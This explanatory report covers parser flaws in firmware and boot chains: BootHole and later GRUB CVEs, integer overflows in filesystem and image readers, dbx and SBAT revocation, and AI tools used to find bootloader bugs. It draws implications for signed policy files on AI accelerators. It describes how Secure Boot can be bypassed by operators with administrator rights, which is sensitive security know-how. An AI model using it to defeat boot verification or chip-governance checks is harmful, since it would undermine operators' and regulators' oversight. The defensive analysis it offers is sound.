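# Parser vulnerabilities in firmware and boot chains, and what they imply for signed policies on AI chips

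## How a boot chain checks code, and where parsers sit in it

Firmware is software stored on a device that starts the hardware and runs before or beneath the operating system. On a PC or server, it makes up the first part of the boot chain, the sequence of programs that runs from power-on to the operating system. Each program loads the next and may verify it. These programs also have to read settings files, pictures, disk structures, network packets and certificates. They do this with parsers, code that turns a string of bytes into structured data a program can act on. Errors in boot-chain parsers have repeatedly let attackers take over machines even when signature checks were switched on. This matters for AI accelerators, the chips that data centres use to train and run AI models, because some governance proposals would control those chips through signed files that the chips must read.

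### From power-on to the kernel

A well-designed boot chain begins with the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which is fixed at manufacture and normally impossible to replace. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, requires an immutable first stage that authenticates the changeable code that follows it.

Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust* describes how the company's AMD-based servers checked boot code as of about 2020. When power comes on, the main processor cores stay halted while a small security processor on the same chip runs AMD's boot ROM. The ROM contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of AMD's root signing key. It verifies a second program, stored in flash memory off the chip. That program verifies the first block of the main firmware against the server manufacturer's key, which AMD has certified. The main cores start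 only after these checks. Cloudflare tested the feature by putting an older, unsigned firmware image back on a machine, and the machine did not boot. Before Cloudflare enabled the feature, its servers ran whatever firmware the flash chip contained.

That firmware follows UEFI, the standard interface for PC and server firmware. It runs in several phases, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) sets out in *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). The early phases initialise the hardware and, as *Peacock* (2026) describes, find and configure the memory. A driver phase brings up storage, graphics and networking, and a final firmware phase picks the disk partition to boot from. Firmware varies in how it checks its own later parts. On the AMD laptop that the security firm IOActive (2024) analysed, the security processor verified the code for the first two phases, and the second phase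 verified the driver phase by a proprietary method that differs between vendors.

Secure Boot, a UEFI feature, takes over from here. It runs a boot program only if a trusted key signed it and it has not been revoked. It relies on four stored records. One lists the certificates and hashes of acceptable programs, and another lists those the firmware must refuse. The third holds Key Exchange Keys, which authorise edits to these two lists, and the fourth holds a single Platform Key, which authorises edits to the Key Exchange Keys. A program that matches neither list does not run. Enforcement is less strict inside the firmware because, as NSA notes, machines set for fast booting may skip the check for drivers that they use often or that have not changed.

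Most PCs leave the factory with Microsoft's certificates on the accepted list, but Linux vendors sign with their own keys. They therefore use shim, a small program that Microsoft signs and that contains the vendor's certificate. Shim starts GRUB, the usual Linux bootloader, and GRUB starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. The table combines Cloudflare's hardware stages with the sequence in Ubuntu's *UEFI Secure Boot* (Canonical is the company behind Ubuntu).

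| Program running | What it verifies | Whose key |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM on the security processor | Second-stage loader in flash | AMD |
| Second-stage loader | First block of the UEFI firmware | Server manufacturer, certified by AMD |
| UEFI firmware | Shim | Microsoft |
| Shim | GRUB | Canonical |
| GRUB | Kernel | Canonical |
| Kernel | Add-on kernel modules | Canonical, or a key the machine's owner enrolled |

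Other distributions follow the same pattern with their own keys. An operator can remove Microsoft from the chain by installing its own keys in the firmware, as Cloudflare did.

### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a program by computing a hash of its bytes and encrypting that hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt the hash, recompute it from the program, and compare the two to confirm that the key's holder signed those bytes.

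This account comes from UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, the relevant chapter of the UEFI specification. According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a signature provides evidence that nobody modified the code and evidence of who controlled it at signing. The paper treats secure development as a separate requirement that the signer's organisation has to meet by other means. A valid signature on GRUB therefore establishes that Canonical approved those bytes, but not that GRUB handles a damaged font file correctly. A flawed version that has been signed passes the check until somebody revokes it.

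BootHole, a 2020 flaw in GRUB's configuration parser, is the standard example. GRUB reads its settings from a separate file, and CERT Coordination Center's *GRUB2 bootloader is vulnerable to buffer overflow* (2020) points out that an attacker with administrator rights could alter this file without invalidating the signatures on shim or GRUB. When GRUB parsed the altered file, the attacker's code could run even though every check in the chain had succeeded.

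The check also depends on the key it uses being trustworthy. CERT Coordination Center's *A vulnerability in Insyde H2O UEFI application allows for digital certificate injection* (2025) describes firmware that kept a trusted certificate in a stored variable that the running operating system could overwrite. Although the verification arithmetic was correct, an attacker could put a certificate in that variable and then start programs signed with the matching key.

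### What the chain reads

Signatures in a boot chain mostly cover programs. Much of the data those programs read is unsigned, or has a signature that the parser reaches only after it has started parsing the data.

| Input | Typical reader | Usually signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot programs, kernels, kernel modules | Firmware, shim, GRUB, kernel | Yes |
| Configuration files | GRUB | No |
| Initial RAM disk (drivers and start-up files for the kernel) | GRUB, kernel | No, in Ubuntu's standard set-up |
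| Logos, other images, fonts | Firmware, GRUB | Often not |
| Filesystem structures on a disk | Firmware, GRUB | No |
| Network packets | Firmware, GRUB | No, though the program they deliver may be |
| Stored firmware settings | Firmware | Key lists yes, many others no |
| Certificates | Boot ROM, firmware, shim | Yes, but the parser must read them first |
| Manifests (lists of components and their hashes) | Boot ROM, firmware | Usually, with the same difficulty |

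GRUB contains a large share of these parsers. Microsoft searched it for flaws in 2025 and listed parsers for three image formats, a font format, network protocols including HTTP and DNS, many filesystems and a command language. They are all written in C, which leaves the programmer to check memory limits. GRUB's developers have restricted what an attacker can feed in. According to the GRUB manual, kernels, separately stored modules and the tables that describe the hardware must all be signed under Secure Boot. But GRUB has to read a filesystem before it can find any of those files, and the filesystem itself is not signed.

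Parsing before verification means interpreting bytes before a signature has shown that they come from a trusted party. An unsigned configuration file is parsed without ever being verified. Even signed input needs some parsing before verification, because the device has to find the signature. A UEFI program, for example, carries its signature inside its own file. The fifth entry of a directory in the header points to a list of certificates, and each certificate begins with its own length. The contents are often in DER, a strict byte encoding with further lengths nested inside. The firmware has to follow these pointers and lengths before it has any reason to trust them.

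A related rule in cryptography comes from *The Cryptographic Doom Principle* (2011), which holds that performing any cryptographic operation on a message before checking its authentication code, a kind of keyed checksum, will "somehow inevitably lead to doom". The rule was written for encrypted messages, and a boot chain can't follow it strictly because it has to read a file to verify it. The same reasoning still applies, because an attacker may have chosen every byte of a file that hasn't yet passed the check. In practice, the risk depends on how much code runs before the check succeeds and how complicated that code is.

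### How a length error becomes a takeover

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. A firmware parser opens a picture whose header gives a width of 65,536 pixels and a height of 16,384. Each pixel takes 4 bytes, so the parser computes the memory it needs:

65,536 × 16,384 × 4 = 2^16 × 2^14 × 2^2 = 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 bytes

Suppose the programmer stored this result in a 32-bit counter. The largest value the counter can hold is 4,294,967,295, one less than the picture needs, so it rolls over to 0 like a car's odometer. The parser then allocates a buffer of 0 bytes and starts copying pixels. It takes the number of rows and columns from the header, where the values are still large, so it writes the pixels into the memory after the buffer.

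This is memory corruption, which means writing or reading outside the memory a program set aside. The overwritten area may contain the address where the processor should continue when the current function ends. If so, whoever made the picture can choose pixel values that replace this address with another and take control of the machine.

Microsoft found an error of this type in GRUB's code for JFS, an older filesystem. The code read a length from the disk, added one, and requested that much memory. If the length was the largest possible value, adding one produced zero. The counter had 64 bits, so wider counters do not remove the problem. GRUB's developers had already written functions that add and multiply safely, but had not used them everywhere. Microsoft reported overflows in the memory requests of six GRUB filesystem modules. It also found similar flaws in U-Boot and Barebox, two bootloaders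 for embedded devices that share code with GRUB.

Errors in reading input are common even in cryptographic software. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, reviews 47 vulnerabilities reported in the OpenSSL library between January 2015 and June 2016 and estimates that better input handling would have averted 35 of them. The researchers advocate a particular approach to parser design and relied on their own judgment of each case, but even a much lower figure would make parsing one of the library's main sources of vulnerabilities.

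### Why the same error is worse before the operating system starts

An overflow in a desktop picture viewer initially gives an attacker only the rights of one user's program. An overflow in a bootloader gives the attacker more control, because no operating system is running yet to confine the attacker's code. That code can control how the operating system loads, alter it in memory, or start a different one.

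The defences that make such errors hard to exploit are also often missing. Modern operating systems mark data areas so that the processor will not run them as code, load programs at unpredictable addresses, and place random values on the stack to detect overflows that change them. Microsoft notes that bootloaders run too early to have these protections. An error that would only crash a desktop application may therefore be exploitable at boot.

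Compromises this early in the boot process are also hard to detect. Security monitoring software starts with the operating system, and code that ran earlier can hide from it or disable it. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) observes that existing memory-analysis tools do not cover the pre-boot phase, and that evidence is lost when the firmware's driver phase releases much of its memory as the operating system starts. That paper and *Peacock* both propose tools to address this. Remote checks are of limited help. Many machines have a Trusted Platform Module, which records hashes of what booted so that a remote party can inspect them, but the module depends on the firmware for those hashes. Cloudflare warns that compromised firmware could submit acceptable values while loading something else.

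Finally, malware that starts before the operating system can survive a reinstall, and Microsoft says it may also survive a hard drive replacement. To survive a new drive, the malware must be stored somewhere else, such as the flash chip on the motherboard. Wiping the disk does not remove malware stored there.

### Errors of meaning, and what must be correct

Some parser flaws are meaning errors, in which a parser stays within its memory but interprets the data differently from how its signer intended. Momot and colleagues cite the Android Master Key bugs, in which a phone used one parser to verify the signature on an app package and another to install the app. The two parsers could read different contents from the same ZIP file, so an attacker could have one set verified and another installed. The eventual fix included using a single parser for both jobs. Memory-safe languages stop overflows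 like the one in the picture example, but would not by themselves have prevented these bugs.

Both sorts of flaw enlarge what a machine's owner has to rely on. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. In practice, the TCB is best understood more broadly, as all the hardware and code that must be correct for a security guarantee to hold. A logo decoder is not a protection mechanism, but if it runs with the firmware's full privileges, an error in it can undo Secure Boot, so it is part of the TCB even if nobody intended it to be.

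AI accelerators also run firmware, and a governance scheme could have that firmware read a policy blob, a signed file that specifies which uses the chip should allow, limit or report. The signature would show who issued the policy, but not whether the chip's parser handles a malformed file safely or extracts the limits the issuer intended from a valid one. Accelerators that accept such files might therefore have the same failures as PC and server boot chains, though a different design of file and parser could prevent them.

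## BootHole: the configuration parser in GRUB

On 29 July 2020 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed BootHole (CVE-2020-10713), a flaw in GRUB's configuration parser with a severity score of 8.2 out of 10. Eclypsium reported in *There's a Hole in the Boot* that almost every signed copy of GRUB had the flaw and that it affected more than 80 shims. Most machines that ran only Windows were exposed too, because they trusted the Microsoft certificate used to verify shim. An attacker could copy a signed shim and a flawed GRUB onto the disk, and Secure Boot would accept both.

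### An unsigned file in a script language

The configuration file, grub.cfg, lists the operating systems and kernels that a machine can start, with the options for each. Software on each machine generates the file, because its contents differ between machines and change whenever the owner installs a kernel or edits a boot option. A Linux vendor can't sign the file in advance, and putting the vendor's private key on every customer's machine would make the key useless. Vendors therefore signed the GRUB program, which is the same for all their users, and left the settings unsigned. Sophos' *Servers at risk from BootHole bug* explains that GRUB did not check the file and that most distributions had no other step that did. Among the versions that read an external grub.cfg, Eclypsium found one that was not vulnerable, because the maker of a bootable tool had added code to verify a signature on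 the file.

Leaving grub.cfg unsigned is more worrying than leaving a file in a simple format unsigned, because grub.cfg is a script. Its language has variables, conditions, loops, functions and many commands. A typical file might show the menu for longer if the last boot failed, or define a function that sets up the display and call it from several menu entries. This lets one generated file handle different hardware and boot outcomes, but it requires GRUB to contain an interpreter for a small programming language. Some of the bugs that developers later fixed could only occur in an interpreter. GRUB crashed on a loop with no items, and it could keep using memory it had already freed if a script redefined a function while that function was running.

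Developers still disagree about how much of this input needs a signature. LWN reported on a 2026 debate about Ubuntu's boot process in which Peter White argued for validating everything used during boot against signatures. Mate Kukri wanted the bootloader to enforce a signature on the initial RAM disk and called optional signing "a completely inadequate defense". A signature on grub.cfg would have stopped BootHole if GRUB had checked it before parsing the file.

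### A fatal error that did not stop the program

GRUB's developers used flex and bison to build the script parser. These two long-established tools generate C code from a description of a language. Flex produces the tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens such as words and symbols. Bison produces the code that works out how the tokens combine into commands. Eclypsium notes that programmers generally consider this better than writing a parser from scratch.

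The failure happens in five steps:

1. The tokenizer meets a token in grub.cfg that is too long for its buffer.
2. It compares the token's length with the limit, detects the problem and calls a fatal-error routine. GRUB supplies its own version of this routine.
3. GRUB's version prints a message beginning "fatal error" on the screen and returns.
4. The tokenizer continues to its next instruction, which copies the token into the buffer.
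5. The copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites nearby memory, including the parser's own records. An attacker who wrote the file can use this to run code of their choice inside GRUB.

The length check worked, but flex's developers had assumed that the fatal-error routine would never return, so they placed the copy directly after the check without a branch to skip it. GRUB's developers supplied a routine that did return, and noted in a comment beside it that they could do little except print the error. A reviewer could see the flaw only by reading the generated code and GRUB's routine together, because the generated code did check the length and the routine did report the error. Eclypsium describes such mismatched assumptions between the suppliers and users of a programming interface as a very common source of vulnerabilities.

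Kiper's *[SECURITY PATCH 01/28] yylex* (2020) contains the fix, which Peter Jones of the Linux company Red Hat wrote. Kiper, an Oracle engineer, is one of GRUB's maintainers. The patch changes the comment and one line of code, which now calls a function that prints the message and then stops GRUB. Jones found the same assumption in many other places in the generated code, including several in the main parsing loop, and described what they did after an unexpected return as "wildly unsafe". The one-line code change fixed all of them. GRUB used the same code on different types of processor, and Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on a signed GRUB for 64-bit ARM machines.

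### What an administrator gains

An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to the machine, according to Ubuntu's *BootHole* (2020). Oracle's *CVE-2020-10713* rates the attack as local, easy to carry out and dependent on high privileges. Despite these requirements, the severity score is high because the damage extends beyond GRUB to everything that GRUB starts.

An attacker with administrator rights can already read the machine's files, copy them elsewhere and install ordinary malware without touching the bootloader. BootHole adds little if the attacker only wants the data, so the common objection that such an attacker already controls the machine is partly right.

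Eclypsium points out, however, that one of Secure Boot's explicit design goals is to stop code with administrator rights from gaining further privileges or installing itself to run before the operating system. Kiper, Burmashev and colleagues similarly write in *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713, aka the GRUB2 BootHole* that Secure Boot exists to prevent an attacker who already controls a system from installing something very hard to detect. Linux distributions extend this restriction to the kernel, which enters a "lockdown" mode when Secure Boot is on and refuses to load unsigned modules, even for an administrator. Code that runs inside GRUB can remove the restriction by altering the kernel before it starts.

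BootHole's value to an attacker depends on the machine. Someone with a few hours of access to a company's server could use it to install a hidden program that keeps working after the administrators change their passwords. The altered grub.cfg is on the disk, however, so erasing the whole disk removes it. Eclypsium cited ransomware and other malware that already used malicious bootloaders. These cases show that criminals wanted control at boot, but none of them involved BootHole.

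The objection is weakest when the check is meant to restrain the administrator. This would be the normal situation for a policy on AI chips, because the data-centre operator would have administrator rights over the machines and might also be the party whose chip use the policy limits.

### Sixteen weeks of preparation

Ubuntu received Eclypsium's report on 7 April 2020 and began working with GRUB's maintainers and other distributions on 22 April. Disclosure followed on 29 July, sixteen weeks after the first report. Kiper and colleagues count around 100 participants from 18 companies and organisations. The maintainers held a weekly call with Eclypsium, Microsoft and Red Hat.

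Correcting the code took little of this time. An attacker could put an old signed copy of GRUB back on an updated machine until the firmware's list of refused programs (the dbx) blocked it, and each vendor had to have signed replacements ready before that happened. The group also had to keep the flaw secret. The changes to shim did not point to a bug in GRUB, but the maintainers feared that a sudden batch of new shims with new certificates would prompt attackers to start looking. They kept their discussions and code on an encrypted service.

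Meanwhile, developers searched the rest of GRUB. Canonical's *Mitigating BootHole* credits the company's own staff with seven further discoveries:

| Flaw | Where it was | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-14308 | Memory allocator | Did not check whether a requested size had wrapped around to a small number |
| CVE-2020-14309 | Squashfs filesystem reader | Size calculation wrapped around when reading a symbolic link |
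| CVE-2020-14310 | Font reader | Size calculation wrapped around when reading a text section |
| CVE-2020-14311 | Ext2 filesystem reader | Size calculation wrapped around when reading a symbolic link |
| CVE-2020-15705 | Kernel loading | GRUB skipped the kernel's signature check when it started without shim |
| CVE-2020-15706 | Script interpreter | GRUB used released memory after a script redefined a running function |
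| CVE-2020-15707 | Initial RAM disk loading | Size calculation wrapped around |

Five of the seven were arithmetic errors like the one in the earlier picture example. None of them scored above 6.4. Oracle's developers found more bugs using static analysis, which examines source code for errors without running the program. The release contained 28 patches. Some added the overflow-checking functions that Microsoft later found missing from parts of the filesystem code. Older compilers didn't support the arithmetic checks, so the maintainers began to require a newer one. Distributions that couldn't switch took equivalent functions from the Linux kernel.

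Some of the patches reportedly left systems unable to boot, and the CERT Coordination Center warned users to test them. Ubuntu traced one group of failures, on cloud machines, to an incorrect record of which disk GRUB should be installed on. Its update put new GRUB modules on the filesystem but left the old GRUB core on the boot disk, which was incompatible with them. Ubuntu released a further update on 31 July. These failures gave operators a reason to delay the next bootloader patch.

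### Later rounds of fixes

BootHole drew attention to the rest of the program. In the announcement that Haxby (2021), in *Multiple GRUB2 vulnerabilities*, forwarded to a security mailing list, Kiper wrote that it had encouraged many people to look more closely at GRUB and at boot security in general. The main rounds of fixes up to early 2026 were:

| Announced | Patches | CVEs in GRUB | Main areas affected |
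|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 28 | 8 | Configuration script, filesystems, fonts, initial RAM disk |
| March 2021 | 117 | 8 | Command line and options, menu text, USB devices |
| June 2022 | 30 | 7 | PNG and JPEG images, IP packets, HTTP headers |
| November 2022 | 14 | 2 | Fonts |
| February 2025 | 73 | 21 | Filesystems, tar archives, JPEG images, translation files, network boot |
| November 2025 | Not counted here | 6 | USB devices, module unloading, file handling |

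Other fixes came between these rounds, including one for a 2023 flaw in the reader for NTFS, the Windows filesystem. The totals depend on how hard people were looking as well as how many bugs the code contained. The increase to 21 in 2025 followed what Kiper called a proactive hardening effort, with reports from three outside researchers, so it is not evidence that the code had got worse.

The March 2021 round included a small mistake in the code that displays menus. When this code put quotation marks around a piece of text, it reserved three characters for each single quote inside the text, but each one needed four. GRUB therefore wrote one byte too many for every single quote, and a long run of them in the configuration file could corrupt an equally long stretch of memory.

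Another flaw in that round was that GRUB's command for loading ACPI tables still worked under Secure Boot. These tables describe the hardware to the kernel and can contain small programs. An administrator could place a table on the boot partition and add a line to grub.cfg to load it, and the kernel would then run a program that switched off its own lockdown. The attack involved no memory corruption, and GRUB parsed and executed the script correctly. The problem was that an unsigned file could invoke the command. In response, GRUB's developers added a lockdown mode to GRUB as well, which disables this command and other risky ones when Secure Boot is on. They also added a first version of stack protection, one of the defences that bootloaders had lacked.

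Haxby (2022), in *[SECURITY PATCH 00/30] Multiple GRUB2 vulnerabilities*, also forwarded the June 2022 round, in which some of the flaws did not require an attacker to have any rights on the machine. In one, a malformed IP packet could make a size calculation in GRUB wrap around, so that GRUB allocated too little memory and then wrote past it. This flaw scored 8.1, close to BootHole's 8.2. The conditions for success were harder to meet, but the attacker only had to reach a machine over the network while GRUB was using the network, so the objection that the attacker has already won does not apply.

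The image readers also needed repeated fixes. Developers fixed one flaw in the PNG reader by removing support for greyscale pictures. They patched the JPEG reader in 2021, 2022 and 2025. In 2022 they made it reject files with more than one marker for the start of the image stream. In 2025 they made it reject files that repeat the marker introducing the picture's dimensions, because a duplicate could lead to a write outside the buffer. Each patch blocked a malformed arrangement that somebody had found, but others remained possible. The July 2020 audit covered the font reader, yet two years later two more font flaws required another round of patches, 14 according to OpenDev's *grub2/grub-efi*. In one of these flaws, described by stack.watch, GRUB failed to check that a character's width and height fitted within the space for its picture.

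By 2025 the filesystem readers were the largest problem. Kiper (2025), in *[SECURITY PATCH 00/73] GRUB2 vulnerabilities*, listed 21 CVEs, and 13 of them concerned code that reads filesystems or archives. Many were again wrap-around errors in lengths read from the disk. This time the developers fixed the filesystem readers and also disabled many of them in lockdown mode. Most servers boot from one or two common filesystems, so the change had little effect on them.

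The Linux distribution Debian went further in April 2026, removing two filesystem readers from the signed GRUB program in an update to its older stable release. Some of the patches for the NTFS reader seemed to be breaking things, so Steve McIntyre dropped them and removed the reader "so we don't sign vulnerable code". He also had doubts about the JFS reader, whose code had received fixes in 2021 and 2025, and removed it too. Removing a parser is more reliable than fixing it, but only if nobody needs that format to boot.

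The fixes have been slow to reach some machines. Freexian's *ELA-1783-1 grub2 security update* (2026) brought fixes for all 21 of the February 2025 CVEs to Debian 10, an old release with extended support. It came out on 24 July 2026, seventeen months after Kiper published the patches and described the flaws.

Only one of the next six flaws, CVE-2025-61661, was in a parser. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-61661* (2025) lists it as published on 18 November 2025, and Mondoo describes it as a write outside the buffer in the function that reads text from a USB device. In four of the others, GRUB could still call a module's code after unloading the module. The sixth was an error in counting open files. Fedora's *grub2-2.12-55.fc45* (2026) includes fixes for all six, added that February.

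GRUB also gained a more general defence in version 2.14, which supports marking memory as non-executable on UEFI machines. This makes an overflow harder to exploit but does not remove it. UbuntuHandbook's *Grub boot-loader 2.14 Released with Argon2 & TPM 2.0 Key Protector* (2026) reported the release in mid-January, and Dubbs's *grub-2.14* also lists an option to block GRUB's command line.

### Searching bootloaders with AI

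Nine of the 21 CVEs from February 2025 came from Microsoft researchers, who used the company's AI assistant, Security Copilot, alongside the more established methods of static analysis, manual code review and fuzzing. Fuzzing feeds a program many altered inputs and watches for crashes, and the researchers ran it on a version of GRUB that runs as an ordinary program.

The researchers asked the assistant which parts of a bootloader were most likely to contain vulnerabilities, and it suggested networking, filesystems and signature checking. They chose filesystems because they were already working on network code and the firmware handles most of the cryptography. They then gave the assistant the reader for JFFS2, a filesystem for flash memory, and asked for its five most pressing security issues. Three were false alarms, one was not exploitable, and the fifth was a real integer overflow. The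 researchers searched GRUB's other filesystem readers for similar code and confirmed several more.

The researchers next had the assistant search public repositories for projects that had copied GRUB's code. The first search mostly returned other versions of GRUB, so they refined it until it found U-Boot and Barebox. The review produced 20 CVEs: 11 in GRUB, four in U-Boot and five in Barebox. GRUB's maintainers released fixes on 18 February 2025, and the other two projects did so a day later. Microsoft considers the U-Boot and Barebox flaws harder to exploit, since an attacker would most likely need physical access to the device.

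Microsoft, which sells the assistant, estimates that it saved about a week of manual review. The company did not say which method found each flaw, so the 20 CVEs don't measure what the AI could find by itself. A more informative result is that one of the assistant's five suggestions was a real flaw. The tool was useful to experts who could check its answers, and the finding was most valuable as a template for the next search. One of the GRUB flaws from the review was still listed as open in Debian's development version in November 2026. That flaw, which is unrelated to parsing, is in a comparison function whose running time can leak information.

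A year after Microsoft's review, an AI model found a serious U-Boot flaw that Microsoft had not reported. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-50T0MN89* credits the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The flaw was in the code that loads UEFI programs. These programs contain memory addresses that assume a particular starting position. If the loader places a program elsewhere, it has to adjust those addresses, using a list in the file of where they are. U-Boot didn't check that each listed position was inside the memory it had allocated for the program, and it trusted the file's stated size. A crafted file could therefore make U-Boot change memory well outside the program and give an attacker control. Shim had a related flaw in 2022, when it trusted the section sizes stated in a UEFI program.

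In both cases the vulnerable code was reading a boot program, the one type of input that Secure Boot does require to be signed. If the loader verifies the whole file before it acts on these fields, an attacker needs a signed file that is also malformed. Anthropic demonstrated the U-Boot error in a test program that passes files straight to the loader. This proves the memory error, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could trigger it on a particular device with signature checks switched on.

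The flaw went through these stages in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Anthropic entered the flaw in its tracker |
| 8 May | The security firm Calif, which had checked the finding, sent it to U-Boot's maintainer |
| 9 May | The maintainer acknowledged it |
| 6 June | U-Boot released a patch |
| 17 August | Anthropic published the details |

The maintainer received the report 39 days after the flaw was entered in the tracker, and the patch came 29 days later. AI tools also found a flaw that year in EDK II, the open-source reference code for UEFI firmware. If models continue to find such errors quickly, the time people spend checking and passing on reports will make up more of the delay. Even after a patch, U-Boot's users have to wait for an update from their device's manufacturer, because manufacturers build their own copies of U-Boot into routers, industrial controllers and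 other devices.

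## Revoking signed bootloaders that contain a known flaw

Patching GRUB did not end the danger from BootHole, because an attacker could put an old signed copy back. Secure Boot keeps no record of which version a machine ran before, so it accepts the old copy. That copy can even come from a product the owner never installed, because the firmware judges a program by who signed it.

Both Windows and Linux have had this problem. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* covers malware that exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader. Microsoft had issued patches but had not revoked the unpatched bootloaders, meaning it had not told devices to refuse them despite their valid signatures. NSA therefore told administrators not to consider the threat fully remediated.

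### The list of forbidden programs

The dbx is the firmware's list of refused programs. It holds hashes, which each block one exact file, and certificates, which each block everything signed with the matching key. The firmware refuses any program that matches a dbx entry, even if the program also matches the list of acceptable programs. Most machines carry a Microsoft Key Exchange Key, which lets Microsoft issue dbx updates for PCs in general.

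Computer manufacturers also sign boot programs with their own keys, and these need separate entries. In June 2026, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) described twelve such signed tools from companies including Acer, AMD and Toshiba. Most were command shells that could alter memory or firmware settings before the operating system started. A machine was at risk only if it trusted the certificate of the manufacturer that signed the tool. AMD declined to issue a CVE number because security support for its affected product had ended.

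Blocking a certificate takes less space than blocking every file signed with it, but it is rarely practical for Microsoft's certificates. shim's *SBAT.md* explains that even the subordinate certificates used for routine signing each cover about a year of boot programs, including the firmware on add-in cards, so revoking one would disable many sound programs. Microsoft therefore revokes mostly by hash. This works well for a single faulty file but badly for GRUB, because each Linux vendor builds its own copies and every build has a different hash.

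On ordinary 64-bit PCs, the BootHole revocation added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to the dbx, which took up 10 kB of the roughly 32 kB that firmware typically has for the whole list. Together with earlier revocations, these entries could bring the dbx to almost 15 kB. Microsoft's updates only add entries, because other parties may be maintaining the same list, so they don't free any space. An empty dbx would have room for three events the size of BootHole. In *Include Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) metadata*, a change to the network bootloader iPXE, Brown estimated that the dbx could hold only a single-digit number of revocation events in total.

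According to NSA, some older devices did not have enough memory for all the BootHole revocation entries. The BlackLotus revocations were a larger problem because the hashes of the vulnerable Windows bootloaders needed more space than many devices had.

### Updates that stop machines from booting

A dbx update can also stop an uncompromised machine from booting. If the update is installed before the new shim and GRUB, the firmware blocks the bootloader already on the disk. Eclypsium pointed out that this affects recovery disks too. A company might also replace a broken computer with another of the same model, move the old installation across, and find that the new machine's dbx already blocks its bootloader.

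In February 2020, five months before the BootHole disclosure, Microsoft released an update to block an old bootloader from Kaspersky's Rescue Disk, a free tool for cleaning infected computers. Kaspersky's *FAQ* explains that the bootloader could start untrusted programs. The flaw became public in April 2019, and Kaspersky fixed it that August. After Microsoft's update, machines from several manufacturers showed unexpected errors, and Eclypsium reports that some became unusable. Microsoft withdrew the update and said it would not offer it again.

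That revocation concerned one company's bootloader, whereas BootHole affected more than 80 shims. Microsoft therefore released the first BootHole updates for manual installation, so that people could test them before installation became automatic. In later instructions for another revocation, Microsoft warned that Windows relies on each device's firmware to write the new entries and that some devices fail to do so. It advised administrators to try the change on one machine of each type first.

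Caution about revoking flawed bootloaders left many machines exposed. Nine months after BootHole was disclosed, Eclypsium wrote that it was still "exceedingly common" to find devices vulnerable to it. Eclypsium sells software that looks for such devices and gave no figures, but its observation fits the fact that owners at first had to install the revocation themselves.

### Replacing hashes with a minimum generation

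BootHole led the developers of shim, working with Microsoft, to design Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). It revokes old versions by number instead of listing every file. The process has five steps:

1. A vendor adds a short piece of text to each boot program, naming the component and giving its generation number. The signature covers this text, so an attacker cannot raise the number without invalidating the signature.
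2. When developers fix a flaw that could bypass Secure Boot, they increase the number by one. A vendor may use the new number only on builds that contain the required fixes.
3. The machine stores a minimum generation for each component in a firmware variable called SbatLevel, which programs can change only before the operating system starts. Shim also contains a built-in set of minimums.
4. Each time the machine starts, shim compares its own generation with the minimum and stops if it is too low.
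5. Shim then applies the same test to every program it loads.

Suppose that 50 Linux vendors have each signed three builds of GRUB with the same flaw, and all 150 builds carry the text "grub,1". Each hash is 32 bytes long, so revoking the builds through the dbx takes 150 × 32 = 4,800 bytes, plus some overhead. With SBAT, the vendors first release corrected builds marked "grub,2". The stored minimum then changes from "grub,1" to "grub,2":

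| GRUB builds | Generation | With a minimum of 1 | With a minimum of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 flawed builds | 1 | Run | Refused, because 1 is less than 2 |
| Corrected builds | 2 | Run | Run |

One character has replaced 150 hashes. If somebody finds another flaw, the 2 becomes a 3 and the list stays the same length.

The real list has remained very short. shim's *SbatLevel_Variable.txt* records that GRUB's minimum generation rose from 4 to 5 in response to the February 2025 GRUB flaws. The list also became one line shorter, because it dropped a separate entry for a faulty GRUB module used by Debian and Ubuntu. Such entries deal with mistakes that only some vendors have made. For example, Debian had labelled a build as generation 3 without including all the patches. In January 2023, the project added a minimum for Debian alone, so other vendors did not have to release anything.

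SBAT saves space, but vendors still have to be ready before the minimum rises. The project defined a new GRUB minimum in September 2023 because of flaws in the NTFS reader, then held it back because some vendors had not yet shipped corrected packages. The new minimum appeared in the April 2024 list.

In August 2024 a Windows update applied new SBAT minimums to computers that also had Linux installed. Microsoft acknowledged that some of them could no longer start Linux and displayed a message that shim had failed its own SBAT check. heise online's *Microsoft solves dual-boot problems with Windows and Linux* reports that many Linux boot disks stopped working too. Recent versions of shim will not store a new minimum that would revoke the running copy, but this does not help when Windows writes the SBAT variable directly.

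### A parser error in the revocation check

SBAT stores generation numbers as text, so shim needs a small parser to read them. In shim 16.1, *sbat.c* converts each number and stores it in a 16-bit variable, which can hold values up to 65,535. A minimum written as 65538 therefore wraps around to 65,538 − 65,536 = 2. Shim should refuse every existing copy of GRUB under that minimum, but it would accept any copy of generation 2 or later.

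This is a meaning error, since the number that shim uses is not the one in the text.

Jeremy Erazo reported the problem privately in June 2026 as part of a supposed four-part attack on shim and GRUB, and used Anthropic's Claude to help draft the report. Solar Designer (2026), who thought little of the report, made the problem public on 18 August by posting the correspondence to a security mailing list under the title *AI slop "Combined chain advisory"*.

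The attack requires setting the stored minimum to 65,536 or more. Only code running before the operating system can write to the variable that holds it, so an attacker would need to have defeated Secure Boot already. Peter Jones of Red Hat replied that such attackers have "already breached the security mechanism" and can load whatever they like. He also rejected the earlier part of the attack chain, which was supposed to get the attacker's code running. His colleague Marco Benatto agreed and did not think the report justified a CVE for either program.

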